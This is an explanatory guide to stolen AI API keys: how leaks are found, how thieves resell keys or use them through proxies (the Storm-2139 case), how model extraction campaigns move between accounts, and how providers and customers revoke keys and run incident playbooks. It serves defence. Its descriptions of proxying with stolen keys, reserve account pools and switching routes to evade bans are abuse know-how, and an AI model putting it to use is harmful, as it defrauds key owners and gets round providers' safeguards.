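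GitHub can also stop a leak earlier through push protection, which refuses an upload that contains a recognised key. GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get past this check. GitGuardian also runs its own search, and in 2025 it sent 2.5 million emails to people who had just published a secret. If thieves usually try a key within 17 minutes, many of those emails probably came too late to prevent a first attempt, though they could still limit the damage.

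Scans of public code miss keys in private code, which the owner must search. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian found that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. Scans of GitHub also miss keys inside mobile apps and keys that malware has taken from laptops. Keys without a fixed pattern are harder to find anywhere. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes its Azure keys as 52 randomly generated letters and digits. If such a key has no fixed part, a scanner must rely on nearby clues, such as the word "Azure", and will make more mistakes.

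Google's old Maps keys have an easily recognised format, but a scanner can't determine from the key alone whether it is a harmless map key or one that now works for Gemini. Finding a key also achieves little if nobody revokes it. daily.dev reports that 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026.

### Storm-2139 and the resale market

The content of requests can also reveal a stolen key. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to generate prohibited images. It found that thieves had taken keys from several companies, but it couldn't establish how they had obtained all of them.

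Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. According to the complaint, a user typed a description of an image into the group's software, which passed it to a proxy. The proxy sent it to Microsoft with a stolen key and returned the picture. The group made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities. However, Microsoft says three of the accused users don't appear to have made anything that broke its rules. A check for prohibited content would have missed them, so the provider also needs the signs from the network, the client and the volume.

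In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and says the company was preparing to refer people to the police. It divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made images with them.

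After the seizure, several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a theft from Azure that might run into millions. The sender may have had a reason to exaggerate, so these numbers are weak evidence of the group's size. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says that the seizure cut off the group's income. It mentions arrests or prison sentences in some of the company's other cases, but none in this one.

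Stolen keys now have an established resale market. Anthropic describes thieves who test keys and grade them for resale. Brokers sell them to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out, then replace it. The thief in Entro's experiment who asked about the account's spending may have been estimating what the key would sell for. A key from a company that spends $50,000 a month can carry far more traffic before anyone notices than one from a company that spends $50.

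People who buy access from resellers can become victims too. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

### When the thief is copying the model

Stolen-key traffic is also extraction if someone uses the answers to copy the model. Storm-2139's users wanted pictures and the hacktivist wanted help with attacks, so neither case was extraction. But Anthropic says stolen keys also supply some of the proxies that serve Chinese AI labs. Unit 42 warns that rival states can use transfer stations to train their own models, though it doesn't describe a case.

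The victim usually can't tell whether a stolen key was used for extraction. A provider's usage page typically shows only the time, the model and the number of tokens, and the answers go to the thief. Even a victim who could read the prompts might see only a small part of the campaign, mixed with requests from the proxy's other customers. A steady stream of long answers from a strong coding model could come from extraction or from programmers who had bought cheap access.

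The provider can search the requests for templates from known campaigns, but it should first separate the thief's requests from the owner's, for example by network address and client software. Otherwise the owner's ordinary traffic could dilute the evidence of copying, or the provider could mistake the owner for the copier.

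## How is a stolen key revoked and replaced?

A company should usually switch off a stolen API key before putting a new one in place, because the thief can use the old key for as long as it works. In a scheduled replacement, the company puts the new key in place first so that its product keeps working.

### Planned rotation

The contract-summary company from the earlier examples could rotate its key in four steps:

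1. **Create.** An administrator creates a second key with the same permissions as the first. Both keys now work.
2. **Deploy.** The administrator puts the new key in the company's secrets manager (a program that stores credentials in encrypted form) and restarts each server so that it reads the new key.
3. **Confirm.** The administrator checks the provider's usage figures until the old key shows no more traffic.
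4. **Revoke.** The administrator switches off the old key.

OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends the same order. Because both keys are valid during steps 2 and 3, the company can restart its servers one at a time. If only one key could be valid at a time, every server still using the old key would fail when the new one took effect. Azure gives each resource two keys for this reason. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* says each user can have two long-term keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

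Step 3 is easy to rush. If a program sends invoices through the model on the first of each month, a week of usage figures won't show that it still has the old key. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a customer can re-enable a disabled key, but deletion is permanent. The company can therefore disable the old key for a month, re-enable it if something breaks, and delete it later.

An expiry date forces someone to replace the key, since the product stops working if nobody does so in time. Anthropic emails the key's creator a week before the key expires if its lifetime is at least 14 days, but the creator may have changed jobs by then. A personal key also stops working when its owner leaves the organisation, so a production server should use a key that belongs to a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person.

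### Emergency revocation

In a theft, every hour in which both keys work is another hour for the thief. At the Mexican software company's rate of about $1,700 an hour, leaving the old key on for one more day would have cost about $41,000. A company that has confirmed a theft should normally work in this order:

1. Disable the stolen key.
2. Find out how it leaked and close the leak.
3. Look for other keys the thief may have created, and for changes to spending limits and alerts.
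4. Create the new key on a computer that the thief hasn't touched, and deploy it.
5. Watch usage until requests with the old key fail and spending returns to normal, then delete the old key.

The product is down between steps 1 and 4. If deploying a new key takes the same time either way, whether to revoke the old key first depends on whether an hour of theft does more harm than an hour of downtime. The contract company might lose $200 of business an hour, so it should revoke first. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages might reasonably deploy the new key first, provided staff do so within minutes rather than the next morning.

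A stolen key may expose data as well as run up a bill. Leon warns in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that a thief whose key works for Gemini can download files the owner has uploaded and conversations Google has cached. A company that has uploaded clients' contracts has a strong reason to accept some downtime.

Sometimes the company can stop the thief without any downtime. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers list the network addresses that may use their keys, and reject requests from anywhere else. If the contract company's server always uses the same address in Frankfurt, the company can turn on this list to cut off the thief's machines, then replace the key in the usual order. It has to list every address it uses, or it will lock out its own staff. OpenAI warns that the list doesn't prevent all misuse. It wouldn't have helped Jesse Davies, whose attacker sent requests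 through Davies's own web service.

### A deleted key may go on working

Large providers check keys on many servers, and a deletion takes time to reach them all. Leon measured the delay at Google by creating a key, deleting it, and sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. In ten trials, the deleted key kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The share of requests that succeeded fell erratically. One minute after deletion, it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another.

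At $1,700 an hour, 23 minutes costs about $650. A thief can also retry a refused request until it reaches a server that still accepts the key. Google's console doesn't show whether a deleted key still works, so Leon advises owners to assume deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch usage during that time. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix".

The delay between deleting a key and the key no longer working depends on the type of credential. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and its service account keys after about five seconds. Leon also cites an earlier test of AWS access keys, where the delay was four seconds. That was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key, so a thief using a script could keep access after the owner thought it had ended.

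Google has been phasing out the slower keys. According to Truffle Security, Gemini began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on June 19, 2026, and Google planned to reject all standard keys by September.

PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after the developer had deleted every key. The slow deletion could explain this, but so could a delay in billing for earlier requests. Owners should compare the request times with the deletion time before concluding that the thief still has access.

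### Why a new key may not end the theft

Replacing a key achieves little if the cause of the leak hasn't been fixed. A developer who wrote the old key into a public program may paste the new one into the same line. Malware on a laptop will steal the new key too, as happened to victims of the fake Claude Code programs. If a vendor lost the key, the company shouldn't give that vendor a new one until the vendor has fixed the problem.

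Revoking a stolen key also cuts off every other system that uses it, which may include a test server, a backup and two employees' laptops. Someone under pressure may then switch the stolen key back on. This is one reason to use separate keys for development, testing and production, as Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends. The company can then revoke one key without breaking the other environments, and knows roughly where the leak was.

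An intruder who got into a developer's account may also have created more keys, as Unit 42 has seen, so the owner has to secure the account and check every key in it. Anthropic's Admin API, which programs use to manage an organisation, accepts personal and service account keys only if they aren't limited to one workspace. Someone who steals an administrator's key without that limit may therefore be able to manage the organisation as well as run the model. If the owner can't tell which keys in an Anthropic workspace are safe, archiving the workspace revokes them all at once, though Anthropic's *Workspaces* warns that this can't be undone.

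AWS can't list short-term Amazon Bedrock keys because a program generates them on its own computer. AWS records their use but not their creation. Long-term keys are easier to find, but creating one in the Bedrock console also creates an AWS user, and that user remains, with its permissions, after the key is deleted.

Temporary credentials can also outlive the credential that produced them. A short-term Bedrock key lasts up to 12 hours, and 12 hours of misuse at the Mexican company's rate would cost about $20,600. To stop the key sooner, the owner can follow AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* and attach a rule that rejects every session that began before a chosen time. Alternatively, the owner can forbid the identity behind the key from using any Bedrock keys. This takes two separate prohibitions because Bedrock has two entry points, and a thief blocked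 at one can still use the other.

### What the providers offer

The main differences are in how much one key can reach and whether the provider will stop a runaway bill.

| Provider | What a key can reach | Expiry | Time until a deleted key stops | Spending controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One project, with permissions set for each key | Optional date; administrators can set a maximum lifetime | Not stated | Monthly hard limit for the organisation or a project, if the customer turns it on |
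| Anthropic | One workspace, or all those its owner can use | From 3 hours to never, fixed at creation; administrators can set a maximum | Not stated | Automatic cap for most organisations, plus lower limits that the customer can set |
| Google (Gemini) | New keys work only for Gemini by default | None on standard keys | About 1 minute for new keys, up to 23 for old ones | Automatic cap for most accounts, plus an optional cap for each project |
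| Azure | One resource, which has two keys | None; a key works until the owner regenerates it | Not stated | Budget alerts, which don't stop usage by themselves |
| Amazon Bedrock, long-term key | Whatever its AWS user may do | From one day to never | Not stated; 4 seconds for ordinary AWS access keys | Budget alerts, which can trigger a rule that denies access |
| Amazon Bedrock, short-term key | Whatever its creator may do, in one region | 12 hours at most | Until it expires or the owner blocks it | As above |

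An optional expiry date doesn't help customers who choose "never". The sample log in AWS's security guidance shows a Bedrock key created in July 2025 that expires in October 2125.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a spending alert sends a message while requests continue, whereas a hard limit makes requests fail. Customers who enter a monthly limit still have to turn on enforcement. Even then, OpenAI may process a little extra usage before the limit takes effect. Google's project caps can take about ten minutes to take effect, and Google charges customers for usage in the meantime.

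Automatic caps are often too high to protect a small company. According to Google's *Billing*, a customer reaches the top tier 30 days after its first payment if it has paid $1,000 in total. The Mexican company usually spent $180 a month, so it would qualify after six months. The top tier's cap is at least $20,000, more than a hundred times the company's normal monthly bill. A company like this should set its own, much lower cap.

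Google now requires many new customers to pay in advance, which limits the loss from a stolen key to the credit they have bought plus a small overrun. But if the customer turns on automatic top-ups, the thief can spend those too, unless the customer sets a monthly spending limit. Anthropic limits how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow from one minute to the next. This slows a thief who starts at full speed, but usage can still climb to the organisation's ordinary limits.

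### What each hour of exposure costs

Anthropic suggests rotating keys regularly, for example every 90 days. If a theft happens at a random moment in that period and nobody notices it, the key stays usable for 45 days on average. At $1,715 an hour, the thief could spend

45 × 24 × $1,715 = about $1.85 million

A provider's cap or the monthly bill would normally end the theft before then, but the schedule itself gives little protection against a thief who spends quickly.

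| Measure | Time the thief has | Charges at $1,715 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation every 90 days | 45 days on average | About $1.85 million |
| Rotation every 30 days | 15 days on average | About $617,000 |
| Rotation every day | 12 hours on average | About $20,600 |
| Alert after two hours, with immediate revocation | 2 hours | About $3,400 |
| Access token that lasts one hour and that the thief can't renew | 30 minutes on average | About $860 |
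| Monthly cap of $500, enforced ten minutes late | 27 minutes | About $790 |

Rotation and detection also work together, since the theft ends at whichever comes first. If the owner would notice after D days and rotates every T days, the average exposure is

D − D² / (2T), for D no longer than T

The second term is the time that rotation saves. Rotating keys every 90 days saves about three seconds if detection takes two hours, or 32 minutes if it takes two days. Scheduled rotation makes a difference only when thefts go unnoticed for weeks. If detection takes 30 days, rotation cuts average exposure to 25 days, which saves $1,200 if the thief spends $10 an hour.

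Rotating keys regularly is still worthwhile. GitGuardian found many leaked keys that still worked years later, and a 90-day rotation schedule would have disabled them. Regular rotation also gives staff practice and shows them which systems use each key, so they can replace it faster in an emergency. But a company with no alerts or spending cap should set those up before shortening its rotation schedule from 90 days to 30.

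A hard cap is the cheapest protection in the table, and it works even when no one is monitoring the account. However, it stops the owner's requests along with the thief's. A company can limit the damage by giving each product its own project and cap, so that a stolen test key doesn't shut down the product customers use. The cap also has to leave room for growth. If the contract company normally spends $180 a month, a $500 cap would allow for a much busier month without exposing it to a five-figure bill. Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to recover the charges, which makes it easier to justify occasionally blocking legitimate requests.

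Standards bodies give different advice on whether to replace secrets on a schedule, partly because their advice covers different kinds of secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2025 guidelines on digital identity, tells services not to make people change passwords periodically, but to force a change when there is evidence of compromise. People who must keep changing passwords tend to choose weak, predictable ones. API keys don't have this problem because a computer generates them at random, so NIST's password advice is a poor argument against rotating keys.

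For software, the payment card industry's security standard requires companies to change the passwords of application accounts whenever they suspect compromise, and also periodically, at an interval based on their own risk analysis. The Center for Internet Security's benchmark for AWS limits access keys to 90 days. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists long-lived secrets among the ten main risks for the identities that programs use. These recommendations fit the arithmetic above because they all shorten the life of a key that nobody knows is stolen, but none of them replaces detection.

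### Replacing keys with short-lived tokens

Workload identity federation lets a program prove what it is instead of storing a permanent key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a system that the contract company could use as follows:

1. The cloud company that hosts the server gives it a signed token stating which server it is.
2. The server sends this token to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the token with a rule the company has set, such as "only the production server may use this service account".
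4. Anthropic returns an access token, which lasts an hour by default.
5. The server repeats the exchange before the access token expires.

The company has no permanent Anthropic key to rotate or publish by mistake. Anthropic lets customers choose a token lifetime between one minute and 24 hours. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a maximum of one hour.

Anyone who copies the access token can normally use it until it expires, so a short lifetime reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI offers a stricter option in which the server must also present a digital certificate with each request. A thief with only the token then can't use it.

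Short-lived tokens don't help much if the thief controls the server, which can keep requesting new ones, or steals a permanent cloud credential that can produce the signed identity tokens. In the second case, the company has moved the valuable secret from its Anthropic account to its cloud account. This is usually an improvement, because the company has one system to guard instead of two, but the cloud account needs good protection.

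A company may also not notice that its switch away from permanent API keys has failed. If an old key remains in the server's settings, where it can still be stolen, Anthropic's software uses it instead of the new system and gives no warning. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the key from every setting, check which credential the software is using, and only then delete the key.

Some customers can't avoid permanent keys, for example because they bought software that accepts nothing else. AWS recommends long-term Bedrock keys only in such cases. Mobile apps used to be another difficult case, because thieves can extract keys from them. Anthropic now offers one-hour tokens to iPhone and Mac apps that can prove they are genuine copies through an Apple service. Android developers can keep the key out of the app by sending requests through their own server.

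### Keeping the key in a gateway

A gateway is a server between a company's applications and the model provider. Each application signs in to the gateway with an internal credential, and the gateway adds the provider's key before forwarding the request. A thief who breaks into one application gets a credential that works only through the gateway, where the company can limit spending on that credential and disable it.

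A gateway makes rotation easier because the provider's key is in only one place. Security for Legal SaaS's *LLM API Key Isolation and Inference Gateways* (2026) suggests adding the new key to the gateway, testing it on part of the traffic, and then removing and revoking the old key. The applications don't change, so a company with 20 of them updates one system instead of 20 and is less likely to forget a copy.

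A gateway also concentrates the risk, because it often holds keys for several providers. In March 2026, attackers took over the publishing account for LiteLLM, a popular free gateway, and released a version that stole credentials. A company that installed it could lose its OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure keys together. Companies that run a gateway should check updates before installing them and be able to replace every key the gateway holds.

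The gateway must also check who is calling, which Davies's web service failed to do.

### Operators with their own accounts

Rotating keys does nothing to stop someone who copies a model through their own accounts. The operator of a fraudulent account can have software create a new key for free whenever the old one expires. Making keys expire after an hour would inconvenience the operator slightly and honest customers much more. The provider has to act against the account, or preferably the whole group of accounts it belongs to.

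When a proxy service uses both stolen keys and fraudulent accounts, revoking the stolen keys ends the victims' losses and removes some of the proxy's capacity, possibly a substantial part. On Anthropic's standard tiers, one stolen key from a customer with a $200,000 monthly cap can buy as much usage as 400 new accounts capped at $500 each. But the proxy keeps the fraudulent accounts, and its customers can continue copying the model through them.

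## What does an incident playbook contain?

A playbook is a written sequence of steps, decisions and responsibilities for one kind of incident. Providers and their customers need separate playbooks because a provider can examine many accounts and close them together, while a customer whose key was stolen can check its own software and find out where the key leaked.

### NIST's structure, and a loss nobody can undo

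NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, used to describe a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Revision 3, published in April 2025, follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework instead. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as deciding who is in charge and knowing which systems matter. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. Staff feed lessons back into all six functions as they learn them. Revision 3 leaves out detailed procedures because they vary too much and go out of date, so each organisation has to write its own.

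Model extraction mainly changes the recovery part of the playbook. A company can restore its files from a backup after a ransomware attack, and users can make stolen passwords useless by changing them. But a provider can't take back its model's answers or stop them from working as training data. It can only help honest customers recover, by reopening accounts it closed by mistake and correcting bills.

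The provider can't make repairing the loss a condition for closing a case, so it needs another condition, such as the operator losing all known access and staying away for 30 days.

### The provider's playbook

| Step | Who leads | Decision | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | Analyst on call | Could this be a stolen key? If so, warn its owner now | The case has a lead, and routine deletion of the logs has stopped |
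| 2. Triage | Analyst on call | Close the case, question the customer or investigate? | A second kind of evidence supports the choice |
| 3. Linking | Investigator | Which accounts serve the same operator? | New searches find no more accounts |
| 4. Scoping | Investigator | What did the operator collect, from which models and since when? | The investigator has marked each account as fraudulent, stolen or uncertain |
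| 5. Watch or cut off | Incident lead, with a lawyer | Will waiting save more answers than it costs? | The lead has set a time for enforcement |
| 6. Enforcement | Platform engineer | Which accounts to close, which keys to revoke? | The group gets no answers through any known route |
| 7. Notice | Customer support | What does each key's owner need to know? | Every owner has replied or support has tried a second contact |
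| 8. Sharing | Threat intelligence lead | Who can act on each indicator? | Recipients have the indicators, their origin and an expiry date |
| 9. Review | Someone outside the response | Which rule or control should change? | Appeals are settled and the operator has stayed away for 30 days |

In triage, reading more prompts may not show whether the use is benign. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that each common method of extracting reasoning also has benign uses. Similarly, Anthropic says that the fake dating apps' instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. The second kind of evidence should therefore come from payment records, business documents or the customer's explanation.

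Enforcement has to happen on every route at once because, as eSecurity Planet reports, copiers switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them. The engineer closes the fraudulent accounts, revokes the stolen keys and blocks the extraction technique on the provider's own API, while asking the cloud platforms to do the same.

The notice to a key's owner should include the key's name, the times of the first and last suspicious requests, and the network addresses and cost of those requests. The owner can then compare these details with its own logs. If the thief might control the owner's email, support should also send the notice to another contact.

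Before sharing indicators, the provider has to decide how widely they may be shared. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) forwarded the government's September advisory to water utilities with the label TLP:CLEAR, which allows anyone to share it. A list of addresses that investigators are still watching needs a stricter label. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published only infrastructure that it believed the operator controlled and that others could use. This rule is sensible because an address from a residential proxy may belong to a household that has done nothing wrong.

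eSecurity Planet recommends rehearsing for account abuse, extraction through proxies and misuse of credentials, including who escalates to whom. A rehearsal might reveal, for example, that only one engineer can revoke hundreds of keys at once and that she is on holiday.

### Watch or cut off

Closing accounts early limits how many answers the operator collects, but it also warns the operator, who may have other accounts in reserve. Waiting may reveal those accounts, but it lets the operator collect more answers in the meantime.

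Suppose a provider has found the active accounts and suspects that there is a reserve pool. If it bans the active accounts now, the operator will copy through the reserve for m days before the provider finds and closes that too. If it waits w days first, it has a probability q of finding the reserve in time to close both pools together. The expected losses, measured in days of copying, are

cut off now: m

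wait: w + (1 − q) × m

So waiting is better only if

w < q × m

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If finding the reserve after a ban would take ten days, the campaign would collect about 30 million more exchanges after an immediate ban. If the provider first waited three days, with a 50% chance of finding the reserve in that time, collection would continue for an average of 3 + 5 = 8 days and yield about 24 million exchanges, so the provider should wait. With only a 20% chance, the average would be 3 + 8 = 11 days, or about 33 million exchanges, so the provider should ban the accounts immediately.

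The formula assumes that the operator moves to the reserve at once and copies at the same rate. It also treats every answer as equally valuable, which is probably wrong. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The first million answers are therefore probably worth more than the hundredth million, and waiting does the most harm early in a campaign. A new model makes fresh answers valuable again. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, so a provider watching a campaign should try to end it before releasing its next model.

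Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned its first, which shows that reserve accounts are a problem. A public accusation apparently didn't stop Alibaba either. Uren (2026) writes in a July 3 newsletter that Anthropic had accused Alibaba the week before of a campaign that ran from April 22 to June 5. Anthropic's later total for Alibaba covers May to July, so some of the copying seems to have happened after June 5, and perhaps after the accusation.

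It is unclear whether Anthropic should have waited longer before banning the first pool. Anthropic didn't say in its September report when it banned those accounts, how long the second pool lasted, or whether it already knew about the second pool. The ban may have revealed the second pool, because the operator had to move the traffic elsewhere. If so, m was short and an early ban was the better choice. But a provider learns much less from a ban if the operator moves to a competitor.

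Johnson reports that in OpenAI's case, the number of suspicious users rose from 4,000 to 15,000 in the few days before OpenAI stopped the operation. Banning only the first 4,000 might have left most of the others active. This is weak evidence for waiting a few days, because the operators may have added accounts during that time and OpenAI isn't sure that all the activity was related. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had been watching since the first activity on July 1 or found that activity later in its logs.

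OpenAI could also make the reserve accounts less useful by fixing the flaw that let the campaign move encrypted reasoning between conversations. Johnson says that OpenAI fixed the flaw but doesn't say when, and that outside researchers reported a similar one in August, after the bans. In a case like this, the provider should release the fix at the same time as the bans, so that any accounts it missed can't keep exploiting the flaw.

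A provider shouldn't keep watching an operator when the delay harms someone else. If the operator is using a stolen key, the key's owner pays for the operator's usage while the provider investigates. The provider should revoke the key at once, unless the owner agrees to wait and the provider covers the charges. A few revocations may not alert a proxy service to the investigation, since it regularly loses keys when their owners notice the theft. The provider should also act immediately if someone is using the accounts to attack other organisations. NIST warned in the previous revision of its guide that an organisation may be liable for attacks launched from its systems if it knowingly lets a compromise continue.

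If the provider does wait, the incident lead should set a deadline first. Otherwise there will always be another account to look for.

### The customer's playbook

| Step | Who leads | Decision | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | Engineer on call | Did the company's own software send these requests? | The engineer knows, or 15 minutes have passed and the company assumes theft |
| 2. Containment | Engineer on call | Would downtime do more harm than further theft? | The provider refuses the old key |
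| 3. Preserving logs | Engineer on call | Which logs will soon be deleted? | Copies are somewhere the thief can't reach |
| 4. Tracing the leak | Security lead | Did the key come from code, a laptop, an app or a vendor? | The leak is closed and the new key works |
| 5. Checking access | Security lead and privacy officer | Could the key read personal or clients' data? | They have listed the exposed data and whom to tell |
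| 6. Contacting the provider | Account owner | Was the thief copying the model or attacking others? | The provider has confirmed which requests were the thief's, or declined to |
| 7. Disputing charges | Finance | Should the provider, a vendor or an insurer pay? | The company has a refund or a written refusal |
| 8. Review | A manager | Which alert, cap or habit would have limited the loss? | Someone has tested the change |

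In a three-person company, one person may have to do all of this. The playbook should therefore list the provider's support address and where to disable a key, and staff should be able to open it without signing in to the stolen account.

Some steps can overlap. If the engineer can't disable the key, the first step is to contact the provider. Disabling the key is usually better than deleting it at this stage, because staff may still need its name and settings to trace the theft.

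A company tracing a leaked key should also look for other credentials stored next to it. Anthropic describes a break-in that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. If the AI key was in a file with a database password, the company should replace both, even if AI charges are the only sign of misuse it has seen.

A stolen key's permissions determine what the thief could read. If the key can only run the model, the company mostly loses money, but a key that can also list files or retrieve stored results may have exposed clients' documents. The company can ask the provider for records of downloads, since its own server wouldn't have logged the thief's requests.

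### Keeping evidence without reading everything

The provider needs evidence that someone else, such as an appeals reviewer or a court, can check months later. It should keep the request records, account and payment files, the detector's version and score, the links between accounts, and a log of who decided what and when. The detector's version matters because an updated detector may give the same account a different score. Revision 3 also calls for protecting the integrity and origin of incident data. A simple method is to store a hash of each file with its date, since any later change to the file would change the hash.

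Investigators can often answer their questions from a sample of the prompts, which is much less intrusive than reading all of them. By the rule of thumb used earlier for test calls, if 300 requests chosen at random from 3 million all contain the copier's template, investigators can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the group's requests lack it. The provider can also limit access to named staff and hide personal details before they see the sample.

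Relayed traffic needs extra care because it may contain other people's confidential information. Anthropic says that DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers who were building a case management system for Chinese police. One of their tools used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Investigators in a distillation case need the relay's technical traces but not the identities of people in those records, so they should keep the traces and delete the rest as soon as they have no legal duty to retain it.

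A customer whose key was stolen should save its own request logs, the provider's usage records, the alert, a record of where it found the key, and a timeline that includes when it disabled the key and when it first contacted the provider.

### Who has to be told

Legal duties to notify depend mostly on whether the incident exposed personal data. In the European Union, a company responsible for the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A vendor that handles data for another company must tell that company without undue delay. The contract-summary company may therefore have to warn its clients, who may in turn have to notify a regulator. American states have their own breach laws, and a company listed on a US stock exchange generally has four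 business days to disclose an incident once it decides the incident is material.

Extraction through a copier's own accounts usually doesn't trigger these duties, since nobody else's data leaves the provider. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report stolen model weights if the theft leads to death or injury, but a copier who collects answers takes no weights. Providers are therefore largely free to decide whether to tell the public about a campaign. OpenAI disclosed the July campaign about two months after stopping it.

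The provider also needs to notify people whose accounts it closes. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI usually takes appeals through a link in the ban email, but some users in November's wave of bans said they never got the email. It adds that users can lose saved prompts, unfinished projects and work for clients. A provider could let them download their own work while the account stays closed, unless that work contains stolen data.

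### Who pays

Providers' terms generally make the customer responsible for usage on its account. AWS's customer agreement applies this to activity the customer didn't authorise, except where AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. OpenAI's business terms have a similar rule. Refunds are therefore often at the provider's discretion, which fits Unit 42's warning that victims have very little recourse.

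A customer has a stronger case for disputing some charges than others. If a key keeps working for 20 minutes after the customer deletes it, the customer has done what it could and the provider's system caused the delay. The customer can make a similar argument if a spending limit it had turned on failed to work. Its case is weaker for charges from the hours before it noticed an alert. Finance should dispute the bill before the investigation ends, because the time allowed may be short. OpenAI's terms have allowed 30 days from the invoice, and Google Cloud's have allowed 60 days from the charge.

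US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, which protects someone whose stolen card was used to open fraudulent accounts. The limit doesn't clearly help the owner of a stolen API key, who authorised the provider to charge the card for the account's usage. Disputing the charge through the bank may also lead the provider to suspend the account. If a vendor leaked the key, the vendor's contract may offer a better chance of compensation.

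### Legal options against the operator

A provider can send the operator a cease-and-desist letter, sue, or refer the case to the police. A lawsuit can be useful even when the operator is unidentified. Microsoft sued unnamed people over stolen Azure keys and seized a website they relied on. Collecting damages from a foreign lab is harder, because an American judgment is difficult to enforce against a company with no assets in the United States. A customer whose key was stolen usually can't identify the thief, but a police report may still help with an insurance claim.

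Governments can also restrict a foreign lab's access to American technology. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* that OpenAI has asked Congress to pass a law on distillation and strengthen export controls. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls such legislation "only a stopgap" and also wants better technical defences and international coordination. It warns that a badly written law could restrict American developers' own distillation while foreign developers carry on. That risk is real because honest developers and copiers may send the same requests, but only honest developers are likely to obey the law.

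### One theft, hour by hour

In this invented incident, a thief uses the contract-summary company's key to run 3,000 exchanges an hour through a proxy service. The exchanges cost 5.6 cents each, or $168 an hour.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 18:40 | A contractor publishes a software container with the key inside |
| 19:00 | The proxy starts using the key |
| 20:00 | The company's hourly spending check sends an email that nobody reads |
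| Wednesday 07:00 | An engineer reads it and sees that the company's server sent nothing overnight |
| 07:10 | She disables the key, and the product stops working |
| 07:15 | She copies the server logs and usage records |
| 07:40 | She finds the container, which also holds a database password. The contractor removes it, and she replaces the password |
| 08:00 | The server gets a new key, and the product works again |
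| 08:15 | She sends the provider the times of the thief's requests and disputes the charges. The old key could only run the model, so it exposed no stored files |
| 09:30 | The provider's analyst finds a known extraction template in 40% of the thief's requests |
| 11:00 | An investigator finds the template in 615 fraudulent accounts and on 24 other stolen keys. Together they send about 20,000 matching requests an hour, and the first dates from 13:00 the previous Thursday |
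| 11:15 | The provider revokes the 24 keys and contacts their owners |
| 12:00 | The incident lead decides not to wait another day |
| 13:00 | The provider closes the 615 accounts and blocks the template |
| 15:00 | A reworded template arrives from 110 new accounts |
| 16:30 | The provider closes those accounts too |

By 07:10 on Wednesday, the thief had used the key for 12 hours and 10 minutes and sent 36,500 exchanges, at a cost of $2,044. If the alert had gone to a phone and the engineer had disabled the key ten minutes later, the thief would have sent 3,500 exchanges, costing $196. This company would gain much more from sending the alert to a phone than from lowering its threshold.

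The lead's decision at noon follows from the formula. She thought another day would give a 30% chance of finding reserve accounts, and that finding them after a ban would take two days. That makes q × m = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 days, less than the one day of waiting.

If the matching traffic was steady, the operator collected 144 × 20,000 = 2.88 million extraction exchanges before the main ban. About 14,600 of them, or 0.5%, came through the contract company's key. The key's owner could not have discovered the campaign from that key alone, but her report led the provider to the other accounts.

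Over the next month, the provider shares the two templates with other labs, grants three appeals, and reviews a random sample of 60 of the 615 account closures. It closes the case 30 days after the last matching request.

### Measuring the response

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the invented incident | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first abusive request until someone recognises the abuse | Customer: 12 hours. Provider: almost 6 days | It looks shorter if investigators miss the earliest requests |
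| Time to revoke | From recognition until the key or accounts stop working | Customer: 10 minutes. Provider: 3.5 hours | A target for speed encourages hasty bans |
| Exchanges lost | Extraction exchanges the provider answered before the ban | 2.88 million | A useless answer counts as much as a valuable one |
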